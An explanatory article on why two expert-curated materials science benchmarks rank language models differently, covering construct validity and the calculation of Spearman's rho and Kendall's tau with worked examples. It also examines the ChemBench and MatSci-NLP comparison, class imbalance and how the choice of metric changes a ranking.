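# Why two expert-made benchmarks in one science can rank language models differently, and what rank correlation shows about what they measure

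## What does it mean for two benchmarks in one science to rank language models differently?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then answers questions or carries out tasks in writing. A benchmark is the standard way to measure how well it does this. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, define a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric, which means a fixed set of items, each a single question or task, and a rule for scoring a model's answers. There are benchmarks for law, arithmetic and chemistry, and often several for the same subject. Some pairs of benchmarks in the same science rank the same models quite differently, although one would expect the rankings to be similar. What to conclude from this is less obvious than it seems.

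To rank language models on a benchmark, a tester gives every model the same items and uses a scoring rule to convert each answer into a number, most simply 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The rule can check a letter against an answer key or have a second language model grade a free-text answer. A model's score is its average over all items, and the ranking orders the models by score. Because models often answer the same item differently on different tries, some testers average over several attempts.

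Ranking models by score discards the size of the gaps between them. On a test of 84 items, a model with 63 right answers ranks one place above a model with 62, which may rank one place above a model with 40. So two rankings can differ because a few models swapped places over a single question or because one model did far worse on one of the tests, and the ranks may be the same in both cases.

### What expert curation guarantees

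Many scientific benchmarks carry the label "expert-curated", which means that people trained in the field wrote, selected or labelled the items. The label is a reason for some trust. *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, found fewer writing flaws in questions that educators had written for student examinations than in questions from crowdworkers or automatic methods. (The educators' questions also turned up online more often, as flashcards and on tutoring sites, where a model may have met them before the test.)

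Questions written by experts can still be flawed, though. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine six physics benchmarks. One of them, CMT-Benchmark, has 50 condensed matter theory questions contributed by specialists. The physicists corrected 29 and discarded one other. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 61.0% on the original set and 87.2% on the revised one.

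Such repairs change some rankings and not others. On CMT-Benchmark, the three models in the main comparison (GPT-5.6-Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) all gained and kept their order. On PHYBench, a set of problems that physics students put together, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first before the audit with 46.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol came last with 26.5%. After the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol came first with 90.2%, a fraction of a point ahead of Gemini. Much of the problem was an automatic grader that could not give credit for a correct formula written in a different algebraic form. The new order is also somewhat suspect, because the auditors looked only at PHYBench questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and removing flawed questions from that group was likely to help GPT-5.6-Sol more than its rivals. A defect can reverse a ranking if it lowers some models' scores more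 than others', but it leaves the ranking unchanged if it lowers every score by about the same amount.

Even if every item in a benchmark is sound, the items may cover only a small part of the field. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, describes the items of any benchmark as in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible items. That larger set is enormous in materials science, which studies how the structure and processing of materials such as metals, ceramics and polymers determine their properties. *OmniMatBench* (2026) contains 3,171 expert-curated problems from 19 subfields, but still describes itself as "a bounded sample of materials-science reasoning". It adds that existing benchmarks often overlook whole subfields, including nanomaterials and gemology. Good coverage of a field is called content validity. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee,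 Yauney and colleagues, 2026) uses programming to illustrate the lack of it. Public benchmarks have plenty of items on Python and far fewer on Go, so a score for "programming" is largely a score for Python.

Experts in the same science can also have different ideas of what they are testing. *MatVerse* (2026), a paper on a language model for materials science, describes two of the field's benchmarks. OmniMatBench divides the subject into four broad areas and mixes 1,910 calculation problems with 1,261 open-ended questions. MatSciBench divides it into six areas and 31 subfields, and takes its 1,340 problems from undergraduate and graduate textbooks. *FrontierMat* (2026) instead uses recent studies, some of them unpublished, from academic laboratories and industrial research teams. For each study, it gives the model the setting and part of the evidence, and the model has to pick the outcome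 or the right conclusion from a list.

A model that has learned the textbook material should do well on MatSciBench, but it may not be able to predict the result of a semiconductor experiment. A table of results could label a score on either task "materials science."

### Constructs and validity

Knowledge of materials science is a construct, as are openness to experience and mathematical ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) explains a construct as a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, unlike a person's height. We can observe only answers to questions, and we infer the construct from them. Construct validity is the degree to which scores on a test reflect the construct the test is supposed to measure. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl introduced the term in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) for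 a problem that every designer of personality or ability tests faces.

Suppose a school sets two chemistry examinations. The first tests only recall, such as the colour that copper gives a flame or the oxidation state of manganese in permanganate. In the second, students read the record of an experiment that went wrong and work out why. Ada, who memorises easily, comes first in the recall examination and fifth in the other. Ben, who spent his summer in a laboratory, does the reverse. Each examination may still be a good measure of its own construct, recall in one case and laboratory reasoning in the other. But if the school labels both lists "chemistry", a university that sees only the recall list will prefer Ada, and one that sees only the other will prefer Ben.

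Validity therefore belongs to a claim about a score more than to the test itself. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), a press release on the review by Bean and colleagues, gives a medical example. A model does well on multiple-choice questions from medical examinations, and people infer that it has a doctor's expertise. The score may be good evidence that the model can pass the examination, but it is much weaker evidence about the rest of what doctors do.

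One way psychologists check whether a test measures a construct, such as a skill or trait, is to see whether its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same construct. Such a correlation is evidence of convergent validity. If MATH and FrontierMath, two mathematics benchmarks, both measure mathematical skill, then a model that scores above average on one should score above average on the other.

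Discriminant validity is evidence that tests of different constructs agree less than tests of the same construct do. If MATH scores correlated as strongly with scores on a geography quiz as with scores on FrontierMath, we would have little reason to think that either mathematics benchmark measures mathematics in particular rather than a general skill at benchmarks.

The check is harder than these two examples, both from Kearns, suggest. Psychologists traditionally compare a new questionnaire with an older, validated one. As Desai and colleagues point out, hardly any AI benchmark has that standing, so the comparison is usually between two instruments of unknown quality. Benchmark makers also tend to leave the construct vague. A low correlation between two reasoning benchmarks may therefore mean that one or both are invalid, or that their makers had different and equally defensible ideas of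 reasoning. In the school example, Ada might also have dropped to fifth place if the account of the failed experiment had been so garbled that students could only guess, and nobody could tell from the two lists why she had dropped.

### A weak correlation in materials science

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SciCustom*, compared the rankings of ten language models on two expert-curated benchmarks in materials science and found a Spearman's ρ of 0.31 and a Kendall's τ_b of 0.22. Both coefficients equal 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and they are near 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Leaving ties aside, a τ_b of 0.22 means that the benchmarks agree on which model is better in about six out of ten pairs of models, compared with the five out of ten expected by chance.

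That is little guidance for a scientist who wants help with alloys or battery electrodes and picks a model from a published ranking. The same paper has a clearer example from chemistry. It compares the ranking of ten models on GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of graduate-level science questions, with their rankings on two expert-curated chemistry tests. The correlation was 0.72 for organic chemistry and 0.03 for technical chemistry, the chemistry of industrial processes. An organic chemist who chose a model by its GPQA Diamond rank would have done reasonably well, but a process engineer might as well have chosen at random. The 0.03 is imprecise because the technical chemistry test has only 40 questions, but the engineer would have had no warning that the GPQA Diamond ranking might not apply to their field.

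It is uncertain how many scientists choose this way. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards, the public tables that rank models by score. They found that interviewees deeply distrusted the rankings, but that some still used them as a rough aid. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues. Eight people recruited through one Canadian department and its contacts cannot represent scientists in general, and a colleague's recommendation may itself be based on a ranking.

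Harvard Agentic Science's *Which LLM Should I Use?* (2026), a guide for researchers, calls any ranking "a snapshot, not a verdict" and suggests asking each model the same hard question from one's own research. This is sensible because the scientist knows what the work requires and can choose a question that covers it better than any public benchmark can. But with only one question, one model can get it right by luck and another can get it wrong because of the wording.

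Gu and colleagues suggest that the two materials science benchmarks ranked models differently because they may focus on "orthogonal knowledge areas or distinct reasoning types". Orthogonal here means uncorrelated, so a model's rank in one area would not help predict its rank in the other. Knowledge and reasoning are two separate explanations. Perhaps one benchmark has more questions about polymers and the other has more about fuel cells, and some models know more about polymers. Or both benchmarks might draw on much the same facts, but one requires recall and the other requires several steps of inference.

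The difference could also have more ordinary causes, and chance is the first to rule out. Ten models make a small sample, and if several are close in ability, a few items can decide their order. Format could also change the ranking, even when the subject matter is the same. Diddee and colleagues found that models at the top of a multiple-choice test on Hinduism could fall nearly to the bottom when the items on the same religion were passages to complete. Training could matter too, because developers use different texts and give their models different kinds of practice. A model that had seen one benchmark's questions during training would rise in that ranking but not in the other.

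## How is agreement between two rankings calculated?

Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ_b compare two rankings by different arithmetic, and a small made-up example is enough to show both. Six models, A to F, take two tests in the same subject, X and Y, with these results:

| Model | Score on X | Score on Y | Rank on X | Rank on Y | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 71 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
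| B | 78 | 75 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 74 | 66 | 3.5 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 74 | 58 | 3.5 | 6 | −2.5 | 6.25 |
| E | 69 | 69 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| F | 61 | 60 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Models C and D have the same score on X. They share third and fourth place, so each gets the average of the two, 3.5, which statisticians call a mid-rank. A and B are the two best models on both tests, but in opposite order. The rankings differ most for D and E.

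### Spearman's rho

The calculation starts from the ordinary correlation coefficient, Pearson's r. For each model, we multiply its distance from the average on the first test by its distance from the average on the second, counting distances below the average as negative. The product is positive if the model is on the same side of both averages and negative if it is on opposite sides. We then add up the products. Next, we square the distances, add up the squares separately for each test, multiply the two sums and take the square root. Pearson's r is the sum of the products divided by this root, which keeps it between −1 and 1.

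Spearman's ρ is the same calculation with ranks in place of scores. It is named after the psychologist Charles Spearman and dates back to his 1904 paper *The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things*. In the example, the average rank is 3.5. Models A, B and F each contribute a product of 3.75, E contributes −0.75, and C and D contribute nothing because their rank on X is average. The products total 10.5. The squared distances from the average rank add up to 17 on X and 17.5 on Y, so ρ = 10.5/√(17 × 17.5) = 0.61.

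When there are no ties, a shortcut gives the same answer. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, states both versions. The shortcut is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σ means "add up over all models". The last column of the table adds up to 13.5, and 1 − 81/210 is 0.614, against 0.609 by the full calculation. One tie makes almost no difference here. In extreme cases, though, the shortcut fails badly. If all six models had the same score on X, it would give 0.50, although X would then contain no ranking at all. The full calculation would end in a division by zero, which is the right warning.

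### Kendall's tau

Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*, proposed a coefficient that he described as easy to calculate and natural to interpret. It compares the models two at a time, ignoring how many places apart they are. A pair is concordant if the same model is ahead on both tests and discordant if one model is ahead on X and the other on Y.

Six models form 15 pairs. Four are discordant: A and B, C and E, D and E, and D and F. C and D are tied on X, so that pair is neither concordant nor discordant. The other ten are concordant. The simplest version of the coefficient, tau-a, is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives (10 − 4)/15 = 0.40.

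Tau is therefore the proportion of concordant pairs minus the proportion of discordant pairs. In the example, 67% of pairs are concordant and 27% are discordant, so tau is 0.40. Without ties, the share of pairs on which the tests agree is (1 + τ)/2, so a tau of 0.40 means they agree on 70% of pairs, not 40%. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) gives the share of pairs in the wrong order as (1 − τ)/2.

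Some papers report the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, instead of a coefficient. *LexRubric* calls this share pairwise accuracy. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which tests whether small models can predict which training data will work best for large ones, calls it decision accuracy. It shows that, when there are no ties, this accuracy is tau on a different scale, so an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a tau of 0.6.

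### What to do about ties

Ties are common on small benchmarks because few scores are possible. Suppose ten models take a 40-question test like the technical chemistry one, each gets between 20 and 32 answers right, and all 13 totals are equally likely. The chance that no two models tie is then less than 1%. Averaging over several attempts breaks some ties, but rounding the published scores creates new ones.

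Tau-b adjusts for ties by changing the denominator:

τ_b = (n_c − n_d) / √((n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂)).

Here n_c and n_d are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, n₀ = n(n − 1)/2 is the total number of pairs for n models, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs tied on the first and second tests. In the example, n₀ is 15, n₁ is 1 and n₂ is 0, so τ_b = 6/√(14 × 15) = 0.41. Without ties, tau-a and tau-b are equal.

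The choice between tau-a and tau-b depends on what a tie means. In *The treatment of ties in ranking problems*, Kendall (1945) compared two existing approaches, one by Woodbury and one by Student (W. S. Gosset), and set out when each is preferable. Woodbury's became tau-a and Student's became tau-b. As Urbano and Marrero (2017) explain in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*, tau-a suits a comparison with a true order that has no ties. An observer who ties two objects has then failed to see a real difference, so the tied pair stays in the denominator. Tau-b suits a comparison between two observers when nobody knows the true order. A pair that one of them has tied gives no evidence about whether they agree, so it should count for less.

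Tau-a is also the average of the taus we would get by breaking the ties in every possible way, an interpretation Urbano and Marrero take from Woodbury. Tau would be 7/15 (0.47) if C were ahead of D on X and 5/15 (0.33) if D were ahead, which average to 0.40.

Tau-b is the natural choice for comparing two expert-made benchmarks because neither ranking can be treated as the correct one. Tau-a would make more sense for checking a shortened benchmark against the full one, provided the full benchmark's ranking had no ties.

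Papers do not always make clear which version they use. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of decisions in cancer care, gives a formula that divides by n_c + n_d, which leaves tied pairs out altogether. For the six models, this formula gives 6/14, or 0.43. The three denominators give similar results here (0.40, 0.41 and 0.43), but the difference can be large when there are many ties.

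The adjustment in tau-b is also incomplete. Suppose that X separated the six models only into a top three and a bottom three, and that Y ranked all six without contradicting this division. The two tests would not disagree about any pair of models, yet τ_b would be 0.77 and ρ would be 0.88. Neither coefficient can reach 1 when one test ties models that the other separates. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which compares automated with expert ratings of Russian-language models, mentions this ceiling for ρ. It pooled ratings into larger groups before calculating ρ because ties also made ρ unstable in small samples.

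Ties probably affect the materials science result too. Ten models form 45 pairs. If no pair is tied, the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs must be odd, so tau can be 9/45 (0.20) or 11/45 (0.24) but nothing in between. Gu and colleagues report 0.22, which is possible only if at least two of the ten models tied on at least one benchmark.

### Why rho is usually larger than tau

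For the six models, ρ is 0.61 and τ_b is 0.41. Both come from the same two columns of ranks, but they differ because ρ gives more weight to pairs of models that are far apart in rank.

We can see this by calculating ρ from pairs as well. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which compares language models' ratings of school lessons with outcomes such as expert scores, writes tau as a correlation between two tables of pairwise comparisons. Each entry in a table is 1, −1 or 0, depending on which of the two lessons has the higher rating. If we instead enter the number of places between the two lessons, keeping the sign, the same formula gives ρ. Models A and F are five places apart on X and three apart on Y, so they add 15 to the total. Models A and B are one place apart on each test, in opposite directions, so they subtract 1. The ten concordant pairs together add 72.5, and the four discordant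 pairs subtract only 9.5.

Two tests of roughly the same thing are more likely to disagree about the order of models that are close together than of models that are far apart. Reversing two neighbours lowers Kendall's tau as much as reversing any other pair, but has little effect on Spearman's ρ.

For scores that follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve in two dimensions), there are exact formulas that connect both coefficients to Pearson's r in a large population:

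τ = (2/π) arcsin r and ρ = (6/π) arcsin(r/2).

| Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

When the correlation is weak, ρ is about one and a half times τ, so it makes no sense to compare a ρ from one paper with a τ from another, or to call the same two rankings strongly related by ρ and only moderately related by τ. Li and colleagues nearly do the latter. Over 25 models, their benchmark and a medical knowledge test have a ρ of 0.85 and a τ of 0.68, and they describe the τ as "relatively weaker" and a sign of moderate agreement. But under the formulas for bivariate normal data, a ρ of 0.85 corresponds to a τ of 0.66, so a τ of 0.68 does not indicate weaker agreement. For the materials science pair, a ρ of 0.31 corresponds to a τ of 0.21, almost exactly the τ Gu and colleagues found, so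 their two coefficients also indicate the same level of agreement.

The exception is a ranking in which one model moves a long way. Suppose a second test ranks the best of six models last and keeps the other five in the same order. Five pairs are discordant, so τ is 0.33, but ρ is only 0.14. If the second test instead gives the six models the ranks 3, 2, 1, 5, 6 and 4, five pairs are again discordant and τ is still 0.33, but no model has moved more than two places and ρ is 0.60. When a paper reports both coefficients, a ρ that is unusually low for its τ suggests that one or two models have moved very far.

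### Ranks or scores?

Pearson's r can be calculated directly on the scores, which keeps the gaps between models, but a single very weak model can then make two benchmarks look nearly interchangeable. For the six models, r is 0.59, close to ρ. Adding a seventh model, G, that scores 20 on both tests raises r to 0.96, even though the tests agree no better on the first six models. The rank coefficients also rise, because G comes last on both tests and so adds six concordant pairs, but they rise less, ρ to 0.76 and τ_b to 0.59.

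Pearson's r also measures only how closely the points fit a straight line. If the best models all score between 95% and 98% on an easy benchmark but are spread out on the other, the points lie on a curve and r falls, even if the order is identical. Rank correlation is unaffected, because stretching or squeezing a scale doesn't change the order. Scores are still better for some purposes, such as estimating how many points on one benchmark correspond to a ten-point gain on another, which ranks cannot show.

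### Why recent papers choose tau-b

Ties are the usual reason for using tau-b. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a study of how to rank models that answer each question many times, uses it throughout because ties are common in its data. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), on a similar problem, warns that tau-a may understate agreement when there are ties. It also notes that tau-b is the default in SciPy, a standard Python library for scientific computing, which may explain more of tau-b's popularity than any statistical argument.

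Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, compared translated and locally written benchmarks on 29 models. They preferred tau-b to ρ because it corrects for ties, which they expected on small sets of items, and is less affected when a model moves many places. *SteuerLLM* (2026), on German tax law, adds that tau-b does not require normally distributed scores and is easy to interpret. Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025), in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, had only eight models and chose tau-b because they considered it robust with few data points. They also tried Pearson's r and found mostly similar patterns with larger values, as one would expect from the table above.

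Not all of these reasons favour tau-b over ρ. Spearman's coefficient does not need normal scores either, and with mid-ranks it handles ties about as well. Eight or ten models are a small sample for either coefficient. Tau-b's low sensitivity to large moves is an advantage if a model fell from first to last because the grader could not read its answers. It is a drawback if the model fell because it lacks knowledge of half the subject, which a comparison of benchmarks should reveal. The best argument for tau-b is probably that it translates into a share of pairs, which a chemist can use, while ρ has no equally simple explanation in words.

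### Agreement at the top

Someone choosing a model cares mostly about the first few places. Test X ranks model A first and test Y ranks model B first, although ρ is fairly high, at 0.61. With more models, the coefficients can be almost perfect even when the tests disagree about first place. If two tests rank ten models identically except that the first two change places, τ is 0.96 and ρ is 0.99.

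The simplest remedy is top-k overlap, the number of models that appear among the best k on both tests. In the example, the overlap is zero for k = 1 and complete for k = 2, so the result depends heavily on the choice of k. Thellmann and colleagues report a real case with Skolprov, a set of questions from Swedish university entrance and professional licensing examinations. Its ranking agreed closely with the one from a translated general knowledge test, with a τ_b of 0.89. The top five models were the same on both, but only one model was in both top threes. For 31 questions from Danish citizenship tests, τ_b was only 0.66, but the two rankings had the same top three and the same top five. They suggest that the best models were far enough ahead to keep their places, while the noise from so few questions changed the order of those in the middle.

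Other measures avoid a fixed cut-off by giving gradually less weight to lower places. Urbano and Marrero describe one called AP correlation, which comes from research on search engines. The calculation takes each model from second place down in one ranking and finds the share of the models above it that the other test also puts above it. It then averages these shares, doubles the result and subtracts 1. If neither ranking is the true one, this is done in both directions and the two results are averaged. For the six models, with Urbano and Marrero's treatment of ties, AP correlation is 0.27, compared with a τ_b of 0.41. Much of this gap comes from the exchange of A and B, since undoing it would raise τ_b by 0.14 and AP correlation by 0.40.

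A weighted tau keeps Kendall's pairs but makes some of them count more. A common choice is to weight each pair by the sum of 1/rank for its two models, which gives 1.5 for the pair in first and second place and 0.37 for the pair in fifth and sixth. With the ranks from test Y, the weighted τ_b is 0.49, higher than the ordinary one. The exchange of A and B is now the most heavily weighted disagreement, but A and B are also ahead of all four other models on both tests, and those eight concordant pairs carry a lot of weight too. So two measures that both emphasise the top of the list move in opposite directions from the same starting point.

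Rank-biased overlap is a weighted average of the top-k overlap, as a share of k, over all values of k. The weights shrink by a constant factor p at each step down the list, and the result lies between 0 and 1. For the six models, it is 0.44 if p is 0.5 and 0.84 if p is 0.9. The second figure is nearly meaningless here because more than half of the weight falls on k = 6 and beyond, where the overlap is complete since both lists contain the same six models. The measure suits long lists of search results better than a short table of language models.

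None of these measures shows how many points a user gives up by choosing the wrong model; only the scores do. A user who picks A because it ranked first on X gives up four points on Y, where B has 75 and A has 71. Choosing D, which shares third place on X, would mean giving up 17.

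## What happened when two materials science benchmarks were compared?

Gu and colleagues built SciCustom, a system that assembles a test on whatever scientific topic a user describes. As a side check, they compared two expert-curated materials science benchmarks to make sense of a disappointing result, and found a ρ of 0.31.

SciCustom draws on about two million existing question-and-answer pairs and a list of 641 scientific topics, each about as broad as a textbook chapter. A small language model tags each pair with the topics it involves. When a user asks for a test, three large models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) rank the topics by relevance, and the system keeps the ten with the best average rank. It sorts the matching pairs by how many of the ten topics they involve, from most to fewest, and searches for the point after which at least two of the three models no longer rate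 the pairs as relevant. It selects up to 100 pairs from before that point, and a language model turns them into multiple-choice questions.

To see whether automatic tests work, Gu and colleagues ranked ten models on them and on expert-made tests of the same topics. In materials science, the expert test was a section of ChemBench, a large chemistry benchmark. The two rankings had a ρ of only 0.42, the lowest of the six chemistry topics. Gu and colleagues then ran the models on a second expert-curated benchmark, MatSci-NLP, and its ranking agreed even less with ChemBench's (ρ = 0.31, τ_b = 0.22). If two expert tests agree so poorly, a mismatch with one of them doesn't seem like a fair reason to fault an automatic test.

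The ten models, from eight companies, were OpenAI's GPT-4o and the chat version of GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4 Fast (non-reasoning version), Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-235B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2, and Mistral Large.

Gu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the breadth of materials science, which means that tests can cover different knowledge or reasoning. They may be right, but the 0.42 correlation could have a simpler cause. SciCustom takes its topics from catalogues of scientific concepts that, as the paper acknowledges, mainly cover biomedicine and chemistry, so it may have had too little materials science to draw on. Medical genetics also had a correlation of 0.42, and Gu and colleagues report no second expert-made test for that field.

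The ranking from ChemBench's materials questions also agreed badly with most of the other tests in the paper:

| Test | Content | ρ with ChemBench's materials questions |
|---|---|---|
| SciCustom | Automatically assembled materials science questions | 0.42 |
| MatSci-NLP | Labelling of materials science texts | 0.31 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.21 |
| MedQA | Medical examinations | 0.01 |
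| IFBench | Following precise instructions | −0.43 |
| MMLU-Pro (chemistry part) | Chemistry | −0.61 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | −0.78 |

Of the existing benchmarks, MatSci-NLP agreed best with the new benchmark. The breadth of the field cannot explain the negative correlations, because ρ should be near 0 even if chemistry and materials science were unrelated. The ρ of −0.61 means that models that did better on MMLU-Pro's chemistry questions tended to do worse on ChemBench's materials questions, and it is hard to see why knowing more chemistry would hurt. More likely, the order of ten models on a small set of questions was partly due to chance, or the scoring program misread some models' answers. Either problem would also affect the comparison with MatSci-NLP.

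### ChemBench's materials questions

Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025), in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, collected 2,788 questions for ChemBench. They compiled 1,039 by hand, from sources such as university exams, exercise sheets and question banks, and used programs to help generate the other 1,749, partly from chemical databases. At least two scientists besides the original contributor reviewed each question. About nine in ten questions are multiple-choice, and the rest are open-ended. Partly correct answers receive no credit.

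Mirza and colleagues sorted the questions by topic, and Gu and colleagues count 84 on materials science. Inspect Evals' *ChemBench*, a version of the benchmark in the UK government's library of AI tests, lets testers run materials science separately as one of nine tasks. It scores each task by accuracy, the share of right answers. With 84 questions, each is worth 1.2 percentage points.

The questions also have labels for the skills they need: knowledge (non-trivial facts), reasoning (several steps), calculation (math that needs a calculator) and intuition (such as which of two compounds a chemist would rather pursue). Mirza and colleagues found that a model's performance can vary widely even within one topic, depending on the type of question and the reasoning it needs. A different set of 84 materials science questions, with more calculation and less recall, might therefore rank the same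 models differently.

All these questions require the model to already know the relevant science. To invent an example, a question might ask why a metal with smaller grains is usually stronger. The model has to know that the boundaries between grains hinder the movement of defects through the crystal, because the question doesn't include that fact. Gu and colleagues wanted SciCustom's own materials test to measure this kind of understanding too. Their instructions asked for questions on how features such as crystal structure and defects determine properties such as strength and conductivity.

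### The 9,466 sentences in MatSci-NLP

*MatSci-NLP* (Song, Miret and Liu, 2023) instead tests how well language models process materials science texts. It combines existing datasets into seven tasks with 169,197 samples in total. Each task gives the model a text and requires it to label or extract something. In one task, the model marks the words that refer to materials, properties or applications. In another, it decides whether a paragraph is about glass science.

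Santiago Miret is an author of both benchmarks, so they do not come from rival groups, but their makers describe MatSci-NLP differently. Mirza and colleagues list it among benchmarks based on "automatic text mining", whereas Gu and colleagues call it expert-curated. "Expert-curated" is the better description of the part that probably matters here, because people trained in the field labelled the sentences by hand.

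Gu and colleagues describe MatSci-NLP as "9,466 classification questions" grounded in experimental facts. The whole benchmark is almost 18 times as large, but one of its seven tasks, sentence classification, has exactly 9,466 samples. Song and colleagues describe that task as identifying sentences that state relevant experimental facts. Gu and colleagues do not name the task they used, but because the number and wording match, they very probably used only this one. If they used all seven, MatSci-NLP would still test how well models label texts, but the figures below for the sentence task would describe only a small part of it.

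Song and colleagues took the sentences from SOFC-Exp, a dataset introduced in *The SOFC-Exp Corpus and Neural Approaches to Information Extraction* (Friedrich and colleagues, 2020). Friedrich and colleagues had split 45 research papers on solid oxide fuel cells, which use a solid ceramic to generate electricity from a fuel at high temperature, into 9,466 sentences. They used 7,630 for training models and 1,836 for testing them. They wanted to help researchers find published experiments automatically, and the first step was to pick out the sentences that describe one.

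Experts in the field marked each word that introduces a fuel cell experiment, nearly always a verb such as "test" or "report". A sentence with at least one such word counts as describing an experiment. This includes sentences about earlier work by other people, general textbook knowledge and suggestions for future work. For example, "Future studies should test this cathode at 600 °C" would count.

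Applying the rule requires an understanding of scientific English and of where the annotators drew the line, but hardly any knowledge of which cathode materials work well at 600 °C. Results from older and much smaller models suggest the same. Song and colleagues gave seven of them a little training on the task, and BioBERT, which had been trained on biomedical papers, did better than three models trained on papers about materials or batteries and came first overall. Friedrich and colleagues got their best result on the test sentences from a general-purpose model, slightly ahead of one trained on scientific papers. Both margins were small, so they do not prove that knowledge of materials is useless for the task, but it gave no visible advantage.

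If the inference about the 9,466 sentences is right, one benchmark measures knowledge of materials science and the other measures how well a model applies an annotation rule to a sentence. The breadth of the field does little to explain this difference. The second benchmark is very narrow, covering 45 papers about a single type of device. Gu and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement, different kinds of reasoning and different areas of knowledge. The first is closer to this account, but two tests of the same area of materials science could disagree just as much if one of them used the second benchmark's format.

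### A test on which "no" is usually right

Only 876 of the 9,466 sentences describe an experiment under the rule, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about the other 8,590, or 90.7% of the total.

Song and colleagues warn that such an imbalance can mislead, and their own results are an example. The accuracy of their seven trained models ranged from 90.6% to 91.5%, a spread of less than one percentage point. (They report micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every sentence gets exactly one label.) The program that always answers "no" would have beaten one of the seven models.

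A score of 100% is not a realistic target either, because the experts did not always agree. In Friedrich and colleagues' study, a materials science graduate student and a physicist who works in the field independently labeled the same 973 sentences. The student marked 119 as describing an experiment and the physicist marked 111, with 90 in common. They both left 833 unmarked, so they agreed on 923 sentences, or 94.9%.

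That figure flatters them, since two people who nearly always answer "no" will often agree by accident. If each had given the same number of "yes" answers but at random, they would still have agreed on about 79.2% of the sentences. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (0.949 − 0.792) / (1 − 0.792) = 0.75.

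A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and 0.75 is substantial by a common convention. But most of the easy agreement was on sentences that clearly had nothing to do with an experiment. The annotators agreed on 90 (64%) of the 140 sentences that at least one of them marked.

A model that answered exactly as the physicist did would therefore have scored 94.9% against the student's labels. On the same 973 sentences, the program that always answers "no" would have scored 87.8% without reading any of them. This leaves a range of only about seven points in which differences in understanding can affect a ranking by accuracy.

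Chat models can also score far below the roughly 91% that always answering "no" would earn. Song, Miret and colleagues (2023), in *HoneyBee*, tested three early ones on the sentence task without training them for it. GPT-4 scored 78.8%, Claude 32.9% and ChatGPT 32.0%. ChatGPT therefore got 68% of the sentences wrong. Since only about 9% of the sentences describe an experiment, most of its errors must have been a wrong "yes" or a reply that the scoring program could not use. It probably answered "yes" too readily or did not stick to the format, and neither has much to do with knowledge of fuel cells.

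These figures are rough. The table's caption seems to have swapped the names of its two measures, and the table lists a score of 99.8% for a model the researchers trained themselves, well above the level of agreement between two experts. The three chat models are also much older than most of the ten that Gu and colleagues tested, and those newer models may handle the task far better.

### What the metric, the prompt and the scores would change

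Gu and colleagues do not report which metric they used for MatSci-NLP, how they worded the prompt or what each model scored, all of which matter on a test as lopsided as this one.

Suppose a model finds 90% of the sentences that describe an experiment but also answers "yes" to 15% of the others. Its accuracy is 85.5%, five points below that of the program that always answers "no". The F1 score, a common alternative, does not count correct "no" answers. It is twice the number of correct "yes" answers, divided by the number of "yes" answers the model gave plus the number it should have given. The model's F1 score is 0.53 and the program's is 0. A user who wanted to find experiments in the literature would prefer the model, but a ranking by accuracy would put the program first.

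Changing the metric can reorder real models too. In *MELT*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested six versions of a small scientific language model on the sentence task and reported accuracy and macro-F1, which averages the F1 score for "yes" with the equivalent score for "no". One version, Diff-Masking, came last on accuracy with 87.9% but second on macro-F1. Between the two rankings, ρ is 0.43 and τ_b is 0.47. With the same models and sentences, changing the metric lowered the agreement most of the way to the level that Gu and colleagues found between two different benchmarks.

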